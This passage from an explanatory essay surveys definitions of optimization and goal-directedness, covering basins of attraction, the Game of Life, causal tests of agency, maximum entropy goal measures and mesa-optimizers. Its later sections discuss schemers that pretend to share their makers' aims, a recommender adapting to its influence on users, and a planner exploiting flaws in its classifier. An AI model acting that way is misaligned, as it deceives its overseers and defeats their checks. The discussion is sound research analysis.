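Flint's claim that the first estimate can be any number is false. The formula above equals x × (1.008 − 0.004x²). Once x passes about 15.9, the part in brackets is negative, so the next estimate falls on the other side of zero. Beyond about 22.4, each estimate is further from zero than the last.

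| Estimate | Next estimate | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | √2 |
| 3 | 2.916 | √2 |
| 0 | 0 | Stays at 0, where the slope is zero |
| −1 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 20 | −11.84 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.416 | √2, after jumping back across zero |
| 23 | −25.484 | Grows without limit |

The definition still holds, because one can limit the basin to positive numbers below about 15.9, or use a wider basin and count both roots as targets. But the program's recovery from 3 was no evidence that it would recover from 23. Someone has to find out where the basin ends, either mathematically or by testing different values.

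### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint describes three ways in which optimizing systems differ.

*Robustness* depends on which features of a system one can disturb, and by how much, without changing where the system ends up. The square-root program tolerates changes to its estimate but not to much else. If someone changes the step size from 0.001 to 1 when the estimate is 3, the next estimate is −81 and the one after is over two million. Similarly, a self-driving car may recover if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if they alter critical code in its memory.

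*Duality* is how clearly one can separate the part that optimizes from the part being optimized. For example, a robot moving a vase is easy to separate from the vase. One reader had hoped to identify the optimizing part by its fragility, since a small fault can disable a robot, but then thought of a counterexample: a well-built AI system that keeps working when one of its servers fails. Flint agreed that duality is not a good test of whether a system contains something like an AI.

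A system is *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing the 2 in the program's slope formula to a 3 makes it find √3. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot move the vase to a different shelf. But making a tree grow leaves of another shape would require altering the DNA in all its cells at once, and a microscopic change generally won't make a ball roll to a different valley floor.

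### Balls, trees and satellites

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system by this definition, because it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and after a push in any direction, as long as it stays in the valley. It isn't very robust, because a barrier across the slope will stop it. If the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier. But the robot also adds weaknesses. One wrong bit in its memory could disable it, or reverse a sign so that it takes the ball to the highest point instead.

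A tree qualifies too. Flint imagines one in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. Almost every arrangement of the cube's atoms would be a haze of gas, but any arrangement with a viable seed or tree in it tends towards a full-grown tree. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree will grow into a different shape but still reach full size. No separate part does the optimizing, since DNA does nothing without cells, and the cells depend on the roots and leaves.

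Flint classes the tree as an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. A reader questioned this because trees grow leaves towards light and roots towards water, and drop their leaves when the seasons change. A tree has no separate part in charge, but that doesn't show that the whole tree has no goal.

A satellite without thrusters to correct its course doesn't qualify, because a push puts it in a new orbit and nothing brings it back. Flint's first answer was therefore right, though he later lists a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into. Another critic pointed out that a satellite without thrusters can qualify if the target is wreckage on the ground, because drag from the thin upper atmosphere gradually brings it down, and that firing thrusters would then count as a disturbance.

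### Why Flint drops the word "optimizer"

Flint excludes the bottle cap because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. The same critic objected that Flint had chosen the basin to be that size. One could instead include states in which some of the water is in the room and check whether it returns to the bottle. With an ordinary cap it doesn't, so Flint's answer is still correct. If a special cap let water in but not out, the water would gradually collect in the bottle, and the system would qualify as an optimizer. One therefore finds the basin by checking which states lead to the target, rather than assuming it in advance.

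Flint answers the liver example differently. A person trying to earn money and the economy together form an optimizing system that tends towards a high bank balance. The person's liver is necessary for this, but Flint thinks it's a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing, just as it would be to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. He would therefore ask only whether a whole system is an optimizing system, rather than whether a thing is an optimizer.

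Filan replied that he did think a liver was an optimizer, since it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep the body stable, but he was asking whether it was optimizing *his income*. Flint's approach doesn't answer that, but seeing how the liver responds to disturbances might. One of Filan's readers noted that the liver senses blood but not money. It responds when the contents of the blood change, but if its owner's bank account were emptied, it would carry on as before while the owner looked for more work.

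In a *Draft* on tools for studying optimization, Altair suggests changing a system's parts one at a time and locating the optimizer in those whose alteration stops the optimization. This would point to the liver again, because removing it stops the earning. Altair notices a related problem. A change might send something like an asteroid into the optimizer, and he wouldn't call the place where the asteroid started part of the optimizer. Removing a part shows whether the system needs it, but to learn what the part responds to, one has to leave it in place and disturb the supposed target.

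### Choosing the possible states

A target set is "smaller" than a basin only relative to some list of possible states. For example, a program that repeatedly sets an 8-bit variable to zero reduces 256 possible values to one. With a 64-bit variable, it reduces about 18 billion billion values to one. If we measure optimization by how far the possibilities shrink, the score rises from 8 bits to 64, although the program is doing the same simple thing. One reader made the general point that anyone can make a system look as powerful as they like by adding dummy variables to its description and saying that they return to zero after every step.

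Flint hoped to avoid arbitrary choices by describing the arrangement of all the atoms in a closed system. But another reader objected that no closed physical system would then meet the definition, because entropy, a measure of how many detailed arrangements are compatible with a system's overall condition, tends to increase.

A ball released on the left slope and one released on the right both stop at the bottom, so many starting positions lead to one final position. But friction warms the ground and air differently in each case, so if the description included the exact motion of every molecule, the two final states would still differ. The target is therefore smaller than the set of starting states only if the description leaves out the heat.

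Flint suggests supplying power from outside, which would stop a system such as the tree from running down. If heat can also leave, the matter inside the boundary can become more orderly. Someone then has to decide where to draw the boundary, and even a single boundary allows many targets. For example, a metal bar with one hot end tends towards an even temperature, and a slightly bent bottle cap springs back into shape. The cap therefore counts as an optimizer if the target is its own shape, but not if the target is keeping water in.

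The observer chooses which claim to test, but that choice doesn't determine whether the claim is true. Once the observer has specified the ball's position as the variable and the bottom as the target, pushing the ball will show whether it returns there.

### Targets without a final state

A target set also sorts every state as either in or out, which doesn't suit every aim. One reader gave the example of a traveller who wants to go as fast as possible. At any speed, the traveller would still prefer to go faster, so no state is the target. Flint acknowledges that the bank balance presents the same difficulty.

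An ordering of states would solve this, but Flint worried that it would make everything an optimizing system again, because one can always find an ordering that fits. The reader replied with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. The rock stays where it is put, whether inside the box or outside, so the only ordering that fits treats all its positions as equally good, and that need not count as optimization. This persuaded Flint that a version with an ordering might be possible if it included a measure of how tightly the ordering constrains the system.

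With a simple target set, coherence requires almost nothing more, because dividing states into two groups can't produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose we add a fourth allele, D, to the circular alleles, and it loses to A, B and C. A population of D will give way to one of the others and then cycle among them for ever. Under Flint's definition, the move away from D is optimization towards the set containing A, B and C. This implies nothing about the cycling inside the set, which Yudkowsky didn't count as optimization. So recovery can reveal a target even if the system has no consistent preference among the states in it.

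Flint's definition also excludes some things that a computer scientist would call optimization. A program could find where (x² − 2)² is lowest by solving an equation, without making a series of better guesses. Overwriting one of its intermediate results would probably make the answer wrong. The program still solves an optimization problem, which only specifies what counts as the best answer, but Flint's definition concerns how a process unfolds.

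A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that even the third condition, about disturbances, is redundant. If someone overwrites the program's estimate with 3, it continues exactly as if it had started at 3, so a disturbance within the basin is just another starting point. This is right for a single disturbance but not for repeated ones, because a ball kicked every second may stay in its valley and never come to rest.

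### Eaters and gliders

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar defined some of these ideas precisely in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). They used Conway's grid of cells because its rules are simple and it has no built-in boundary between an agent and its surroundings. They place a pattern *p* in a context *c*, the rest of the board, and run the game. The pattern is robust for a target set *P* within a set of contexts *C* if, for every context in *C*, the board eventually reaches a state in *P*. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds.

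They match Flint's examples with patterns from the game. Like a bottle cap, a block (four live cells in a square) stays as it is until something hits it. Like a satellite, a glider travels across the board and doesn't return to its path after a collision. An eater is like the ball in the valley. It can absorb a glider that arrives on a suitable path and return to its original form, so a range of starting states lead to the same final state, a board with only the eater on it. They also imagine a mobile eater that looks for patterns to consume, which would correspond to the ball with a robot.

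The disturbances are part of the starting board. To test what happens if something hits the eater after 100 steps, one places a glider at the right distance to arrive then, so nobody has to break the rules of the game by changing the board partway through.

Even here, the definition doesn't exclude trivial targets by itself. For any pattern, the target set could be every board that contains the pattern in its starting place. The pattern would then meet that target at step zero in every context. Krakovna and Kumar therefore need a way to determine when a target set is too large. They consider counting the boards in the set, measuring the live area, or using the length of the shortest program that describes the set, but they leave the choice open.

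They also withdrew their own example of the empty board, which they had first counted as an optimizing system because a few stray live cells on it soon die out. But stray cells also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every such pattern would count, including the block. One reader accepted this and proposed treating the pattern and the distant empty space as separate systems. Similarly, two planets 20 light years away might be about to collide whatever people on Earth were doing, and the collision would not be evidence of people's aims.

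Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability may conflict. They describe a pattern that works as a computer and prints a result that depends on its input. Changing the input gives the pattern a new target, which makes it easy to retarget but also means that any context that alters the input will prevent it from reaching the original target. Similarly, the robot in the valley might bring the ball down from anywhere and past any barrier, but head for the top after a tiny change to its memory. Evidence that a system overcomes obstacles in its surroundings is therefore not evidence that its target will last, or that the system would resist someone changing that target.

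### Whether the ball should count

Flint counts the ball as an optimizer, and also a black hole that draws in the matter around it. He said that his definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail notes that most attempts at a definition count any system moving towards an attractor (the mathematical term for what Flint calls a target set) as an optimizer. Like Flint, Dovetail accepts that these systems are optimizers, and it uses "agents" for the more interesting cases.

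Nagel excluded the marble in the bowl, but he was defining goal-directedness, while Flint and Dovetail are defining optimization. Both choices are reasonable. But if "optimizing system" covers marbles, showing that an AI system is one doesn't show that it has a goal in any stronger sense. Flint's reviewer similarly objected that, because bacteria spread and a warming climate can warm itself further, a theory of "optimization risks" would have to include pandemics and global warming, which need very different solutions. The reviewer thought that agency also requires learning, so that an agent can steer towards an outcome in many possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

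Only the end-state sense of goal-directedness clearly still applies, and it becomes stricter because the system has to reach the same end states from many starting points. An observer can therefore predict where the ball will stop without tracking its bounces. The system doesn't need to represent its target, as the tree example shows.

The adjustment sense applies to the ball only in part, because the ball takes a new path after a push but always by rolling downhill. If a wall blocks the slope, the ball will come to rest against it, even if a short climb would let it roll on to the bottom, whereas the robot would carry the ball over the wall.

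## Can behaviour under changed circumstances identify a goal?

Pushing a ball changes its position but not the effect of rolling. A more demanding test changes the effects of a system's actions and checks whether the system starts acting differently. Wiring the heater backwards is such a test, and a householder would pass it by soon leaving the heater off. A thermostat recovers when somebody opens a window, so it passes Flint's test, but it fails this one because its rule for switching the heater on does not depend on what the heater does to the room.

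In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it wouldn't grow if somebody widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues think a method that considers only what a system actually does, like that of Orseau and colleagues, could mistake the rock for an agent.

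### Causal models and interventions

A causal model lists variables and, for each one, the other variables that directly affect it. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. One variable records whether his sprinkler is on, and another records how green the grass is. An arrow from the sprinkler variable to the grass variable means that the sprinkler affects the grass. To check this, someone can intervene by setting the sprinkler by hand, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the grass changes.

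Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. The grass's mechanism is how it responds to water, and the sprinkler's is Jones's watering policy. People can intervene on mechanisms too, for example by replacing the lawn with a type of grass that needs less water. If Jones then waters less, the model needs an arrow from the grass's mechanism to his policy, in addition to the arrow from the sprinkler to the grass. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of influence between mechanisms.

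The test works only if Jones can find out about the new grass. If somebody secretly replaced the lawn and he kept watering, that wouldn't show that he doesn't care about it.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. An experimenter can change the ice or where the cheese is placed, and repeat the trial until the mouse has had time to learn.

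| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse that switches sides as the table predicts is responding both to the ice and to where the cheese is placed. To learn whether the mouse values its position or the cheese for its own sake, the experimenter can give it cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The model includes no further outcome that depends on the cheese, so the method identifies cheese as the target.

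The experimenter also has to check that the mouse adjusts its choices because of their effects. A wooden door gets stiffer when the climate turns damp, but it would do so even if nobody ever used it. To test the mouse, the experimenter makes the floor so slippery that the mouse's choice has no effect on where it lands. A mouse that wants cheese then has no reason to adjust its choice to where the cheese is. If the mouse still adjusted its choice, just as the door would still stiffen, the choice wouldn't count as a decision under this method.

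Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and targets in a model, under certain assumptions. The main ones are that agents always choose the best policy available, that they break ties consistently, and that the experimenter can impose any rule on any variable in a way the agents can adapt to. They also had to assume that different agents don't share a target, since the procedure would treat a robot and a person with the same target as one agent. The theorem therefore concerns ideal agents. A real mouse might want the cheese and still be slow to notice that the ice has changed, so adapting is much stronger evidence for a goal than failing to adapt is against one.

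### Targets and side effects

Kenton and colleagues suggest using the test to distinguish the effects a system aims at from its side effects. This helps with Filan's question about whether his liver is optimizing his income. If a trust guaranteed his bank account the same income whether he was healthy, ill or dead, his liver would carry on exactly as before even though it no longer affected that income, so the income was a side effect.

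The test can also reveal a target that designers meant to exclude. A program that recommends articles might push people towards extreme views because their clicks are then easier to predict. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier proposed, with others, rewarding such a program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that changing the real user would not increase its reward. *Discovering Agents* considers what would happen if people reacted differently to recommendations. If the designers had built the user model from past clicks, as is common, different reactions would produce a different model, and the program would learn to recommend different things. It would be adapting to its own influence on people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent. The proposal avoids this only if the predictions come from a source that doesn't depend on how recommendations change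 people.

### Thermostats and their makers

By this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count a reinforcement learning training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The resulting policy generally isn't an agent, because it stops changing when training ends.

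They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But including the creator makes the test very easy to pass. A bottle cap passes together with its factory, because the factory would make wider caps if bottles had wider necks. The rock passes too if a plumber chose it to block the pipe. In these cases the factory and the plumber adapt, and the cap and the rock are only evidence of their goals, as the Corolla is evidence about its designers.

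Ryan Carey raised a related difficulty in a comment on zac_kenton's forum summary of the paper, also called *Discovering Agents* (2022). He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a way to identify them. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. Everitt wanted to distinguish these cases from "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

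One way to draw this distinction is by how quickly a system adapts. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. *Agency from a causal perspective* treats speed as one of several ways in which adaptation varies by degree. It also notes that people can teach a language model some things in the prompt, the text they give it to respond to. A model can therefore adapt after training ends, so a policy that is fixed in one sense may still pass the test.

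### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Discovering Agents* classifies each variable as either a decision or not. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a measure of degree, and used Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps predict behaviour. They define a system's goal-directedness towards a utility function as how well its choices can be predicted by assuming that it is optimizing that function.

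If the hypothesis were that the system optimizes perfectly, a single mistake would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average level of success the system could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume as little as possible about how the system behaves. Entropy is the standard measure of randomness, so they call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single choice, these policies have the form

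P(action) = exp(β × U(action)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × U) over all available actions

where U(action) is the expected utility of the action. The number β represents how reliably the system chooses the better action. When β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β increases it chooses the best action more and more often. The score is then

goal-directedness in bits = the average of log₂(n × P(action taken)), for whichever β makes this highest

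where n is the number of available actions. The formula compares the goal's predictions with random guessing, which would give each action a probability of 1/n. For a series of choices, one adds the logarithms together, and U has to take later choices into account.

Their example is another mouse, this time on a floor without ice. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The calculation goes as follows:

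1. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese gives it a probability of exp(β) ÷ (exp(β) + exp(−β)) of going towards the cheese.
2. The best prediction is 80%, which requires β to be about 0.69. (A prediction of 90% would give a final score of only 0.21 bits.)
3. When the mouse goes towards the cheese, the logarithm is log₂(2 × 0.8), or about 0.68. When it goes the other way, the logarithm is log₂(2 × 0.2), or about −1.32.
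4. The average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits.

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 1. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1, with a negative β, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative for any system that does worse than chance.

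This measure avoids two faults of earlier attempts to include utilities in optimization power. Doubling every utility halves the best β and leaves the score the same. Adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening doesn't change the score either, because it doesn't affect the expected utility of any action. But the maximum score depends on the size of the task. Ten choices between two actions allow up to 10 bits, so a system can score higher because the task gave more opportunity to see evidence of a goal, not because the system pursues it more reliably.

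### Goals a system cannot affect

MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. If none of the system's actions change its utility, every policy achieves the same average utility, and the most random policy gives every action equal probability. Assuming that the system has this goal therefore predicts its behaviour no better than guessing. A utility function that assigns zero to everything scores zero for the same reason.

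In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard challenge the definition with variations on the mouse. In one, the mouse may be looking for cheese, but there isn't any, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random is indistinguishable from trying to get cheese. The theorem gives this mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so the result doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean there isn't one. The mouse is in the same position as Scheffler's cat, which waits at a hole from which no mouse emerges. An observer could learn more about whether the mouse is looking for cheese by putting cheese in the maze.

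Another variation replaces the mouse with a stone. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem may already cover this case, and the formula correctly gives zero, log₂(1 × 1), if staying still is the only action listed. But if someone listed left, right and staying still as possible actions, and assumed that moving in one of the two directions would get the stone the cheese, the stone would score about 0.58 bits for avoiding cheese, because it always stays still, which is one of the two actions that miss it. The measure therefore requires an accurate list of what the system can do.

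In the third variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the theorem might apply, depending on how one represents the situation. Someone could draw an arrow from the mouse's choice to the outcome even though both choices have the same outcome, and the theorem as stated wouldn't cover that model. But its proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility, which is still true, so the score is zero with or without the arrow. If the model also recorded how long the mouse took to reach the black hole, the mouse's choices might make a difference, and it could get a positive score for the different goal of arriving late.

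In the last case, two mice move at the same time, and each can smell the cheese and see the other's decisions. Each decision depends on the other, so the arrows form a loop, and the measure applies only to models without loops. A mouse that sees its rival move away from the cheese would have to work out whether the rival was bluffing or had a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for such situations, but they require further assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating, and the amount of calculation can grow exponentially.

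The definition doesn't answer this case as it stands, partly because each mouse is described as seeing a decision that the other is still making. If each saw only the other's previous move, there would be no loop, and one could score either mouse by treating the other as part of its surroundings. But that score might not hold once the other mouse learned to behave differently.

### When several parts make one agent

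*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends the causal approach to groups. It treats a group as a single agent when we can successfully predict its behaviour by regarding its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. One of its examples, taken from *Discovering Agents*, is a common type of reinforcement learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, while the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither part is trying to maximize the reward, but the two together behave as if they were.

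Kenton and colleagues accepted both a detailed model with two agents and a simpler one with a single agent that pursues the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues explain why both can be correct by giving conditions under which a simpler model faithfully represents the causal relationships in a more detailed one. The parts of a system can therefore have different targets from the whole.

Constant utility functions fit any behaviour, so Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes the rock in the pipe, but not the wooden door. The door behaves differently in different climates, and stiffening in damp weather is as rational as anything else if every outcome is equally good. To exclude the door, one also has to check, as Kenton and colleagues do, whether the response disappears when the door's behaviour has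 no effects.

### Searching for an unknown goal

MacDermott and colleagues also give a version of their measure for when nobody knows what the system might be optimizing. The observer chooses some variables that the system might care about, considers every utility function over them, and takes the highest score. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three possibilities: it prefers getting the cheese, prefers not getting it, or doesn't care. For more complicated variables, they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it to improve the predictions.

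One experiment used simulated agents in a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge and occasional gusts of wind. Widening the goal from one square to three lowered an optimal agent's score for the true goal from 37.8 to 16.8 (in natural-log units, not bits). More policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. But the highest score from a search over possible targets hardly changed, going from 34.3 to 33.6. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the search found a target containing only those squares, which predicted the agent's path better than the goal it had been given.

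With the one-square goal, the search scored less than the true goal's 37.8. If the network could represent the true goal, the search missed a better answer. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search guarantees only a lower bound, because it can get stuck on a utility function that isn't the best. A high score therefore shows that some goal in the chosen class predicts the behaviour well, but a low score may mean only that the search failed or that nobody included the right variable.

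The class of utility functions can also be too broad. If it includes utility functions over the system's own actions, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, just as Shah's twitching robot perfectly maximizes a utility function for twitching. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They avoid the problem by using utility functions over other variables, such as the system's position in a grid.

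A high score also doesn't show which goal is correct, since the same behaviour can fit many reward functions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this often doesn't matter, because someone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour can use any of these functions. It matters more when someone wants to predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that the maximum entropy measure can show that behaviour fits some utility function, but not that this function is the agent's own.

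Means and ends are especially hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, its score for the intermediate state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. A mouse that wants to eat cheese therefore looks at least as determined to reach the square where the cheese is as to eat the cheese. This lets an observer find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting to see whether the system achieves it. But to learn whether the mouse wants the square or the cheese, an observer has to separate the two, as in the experiment on the ice.

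Rajcic and Søgaard extend this worry to how the goal is described. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese today, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments can test some of these possibilities, such as by swapping in a different kind of cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand. But each experiment distinguishes only between the descriptions that somebody has thought to compare.

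Both methods therefore still need someone to supply the candidate goals. The maximum entropy measure needs a utility function or a class of them. *Discovering Agents* needs a list of variables instead. If that list left out the cheese, the method would identify the mouse's position as its target.

*Discovering Agents* and the maximum entropy measure both also need an assumption about how systems turn aims into actions, the same difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann found with the commuter who sometimes misses her train. *Discovering Agents* assumes that agents choose the best policy available, which rules out the possibility that she acts against her own aims. The maximum entropy measure allows for that possibility by letting β be negative, but it then gives "she wants to catch the train" exactly the same score as "she wants to miss it and acts against her own aims", so it can't distinguish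 them.

The maximum entropy score also applies only to the circumstances in which it was measured. Suppose a mouse has always found its cheese under a lamp. "It wants cheese" and "it goes to the lamp" predict the same movements and get the same score until somebody moves the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that combining their measure with the interventions in *Discovering Agents* might distinguish true goals from ones that happened to fit, but they left this for future work. They also thought that examining a system's internals might reveal which variables matter to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes up that suggestion by combining tests of an agent's behaviour in a grid with probes of its internal representations.

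## Must an optimizer contain a search or a stored goal?

Someone who could read the workings of the mouse's brain might be able to tell whether the mouse wants the cheese without moving the lamp. Filan had hoped for a definition of optimization that could be applied in the same way, by reading a system's source code. When he later reviewed his essay, he still thought of agency as a mechanical fact about a system, but he knew of no such definition.

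### Search as the test

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of an optimizer in terms of its internal workings. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of options, such as actions or plans, for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap runs no search, so it isn't an optimizer, though the person who designed it was. Training optimizes an image classifier for accuracy, but the finished classifier generally doesn't optimize anything itself.

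"Risks from Learned Optimization" raises the concern that training might produce a network that runs its own search without anyone noticing. The paper calls the training program the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta"). The network's objective may differ from the one its makers used to train it.

On Filan's podcast, AXRP, Hubinger explained why he preferred this definition to the intentional stance. Suppose people train a network on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit. One possible network searches for a route to the exit, another searches for a route to the arrow, and a third has no objective and follows rules of thumb. All three could behave identically in training but differently in a large maze with the arrow in the middle. Filan objected that training mostly selects networks for their behaviour, so their behaviour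 might be easier to predict than their internals. Hubinger agreed that training selects for behaviour, but said that if several networks behave equally well in training, something else decides which one emerges, such as how simple each is internally.

The definition also excludes utility functions that could be fitted to any system's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a bottle cap has a "behavioral objective", the aim that a perfect observer would infer from its behaviour, but that aim is only to behave like a bottle cap. A mesa-objective has to be the criterion that the search uses. In a footnote, they assume that search will produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

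### Systems that fail the test

Critics thought the definition was too narrow. One doubted that humans meet it, since presumably no part of the brain encodes an objective function that the rest of the brain maximizes. But Hubinger and colleagues had used humans as their example of mesa-optimizers that evolution produced.

The same critic described a small network in a simulated world of chests and keys. The network passes each input through its layers once, with no explicit search, and learns to go to the nearest key, so in effect it maximizes keys. If its makers wanted it to open chests, it has the wrong target, and checking for internal search would not have revealed this. The critic therefore recommended studying any system that stays capable in new situations while aiming at the wrong thing, regardless of how it works internally.

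Abram Demski, who suggested the bottle cap example to Filan, argued in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimizer" for two different ideas. In *selection*, a process tries options, evaluates each one, and keeps the best. A program that tests many settings for a neural network can try bad ones, because only the final choice counts. In *control*, a system acts in the world and gets no retries. A heat-seeking missile follows a single path, and every turn affects where it can go next.

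Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power suits selection better than control. A selection process usually has a list of options and a scoring rule, so an observer can compare its result with a random pick. A controller produces only one outcome, so the observer has to imagine the alternatives, decide what would have happened without the controller, and often guess its goal.

Demski's examples, with natural selection added, show that a system can have a search without a stored target, or the reverse:

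| System | Does it try and compare options? | Does it store a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Tree | No | No obvious one |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, the temperature on the dial |
| Guided missile | Probably not, if it steers by formula | Yes, the tracked position of what it is chasing |
| Natural selection | Yes, by which organisms survive | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes |

The missile is a difficult case for Hubinger and colleagues because it may have a simple model of the world and a stored target, but without a search it has no objective in their sense.

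A chess program involves both selection and control. It gets one chance at each move of a real game, so it is a controller, but it chooses the move by trying many possibilities in its own model of the game. Filan's example, UCB, is harder to classify. At each step, it scores every option by its average payoff so far plus an allowance for uncertainty, and takes the highest. That looks like a search with an explicit score. But Demski classes the problem UCB solves as control, because every choice earns a real payoff and a bad one can't be taken back. He came to suspect that selection and control are different ways of analysing a system, not different kinds of system. Reading UCB's code doesn't settle how to classify it, since nobody disputes what the code does.

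### A separate place for the goal

Joe Carlsmith noticed that some accounts of deceptive AI treat a model as having a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine", which immediately pursues any new goal someone puts in the slot.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this picture. Their main target is the argument that training will probably produce schemers, systems that pretend to share their makers' aims so that they can pursue others later, because far more possible goals would lead to scheming than to honesty. They reply that one can't get probabilities just by counting possibilities. Belrose later described their criticism of goal slots as "an argument in the alternative", for people who still thought that counting might work if goals were the basic causes of behaviour.

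Goal reductionism is the view that a trained network has many habits, which different situations trigger. People may find it useful to summarize these habits as a goal, but the goal describes the behaviour rather than producing it. Proponents argue that a separate slot for storing a goal would be inefficient, because the rest of the network would have to work with any goal. It would have to keep information that its current goal doesn't need, and it couldn't take shortcuts that suit only that goal. Training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

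A critic replied that evolution also shaped whole organisms, yet they still have distinct parts. The critic added that goals could be reduced to a mechanism rather than to behaviour. Both replies are fair. The efficiency argument makes a slot that could hold any goal unlikely, but a network could still have a part that switches it among a few aims.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital planning system that does contain a search. It uses a language model to generate many surgical plans and a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They think a more powerful search would find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to produce ruthless schemes for avoiding lawsuits, such as blackmailing the management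 into cancelling all surgery.

This system fits the 2019 definition exactly. Its readable code shows that the classifier is the objective, but predicting what the system will do requires finding out which plans the classifier scores highly. The critic mostly accepted the example as a case where an internal goal doesn't correspond neatly to anything in the world, but expected training to make such a goal roughly match something in the world.

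Another argument for internal search is that one general method for solving problems could be shorter than a separate solution to each, so training that favours simplicity might find it. The critic who suggested this doubted that it held for current kinds of network, and said that nobody understood general-purpose search well enough to define it rigorously. Without a rigorous definition, it is very hard to check whether a network contains such a search.

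Flint's idea of retargetability offers a more practical test. If a small change in one place can retarget the whole system, that place plays the role of a goal. A thermostat's dial passes, though a thermostat runs no search. The hospital's classifier also passes, because replacing it with one that estimates cost would produce cheap plans. A network that was only a collection of habits would fail, because someone would have to change the habits one by one to retarget it.

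### What flexible agents must know

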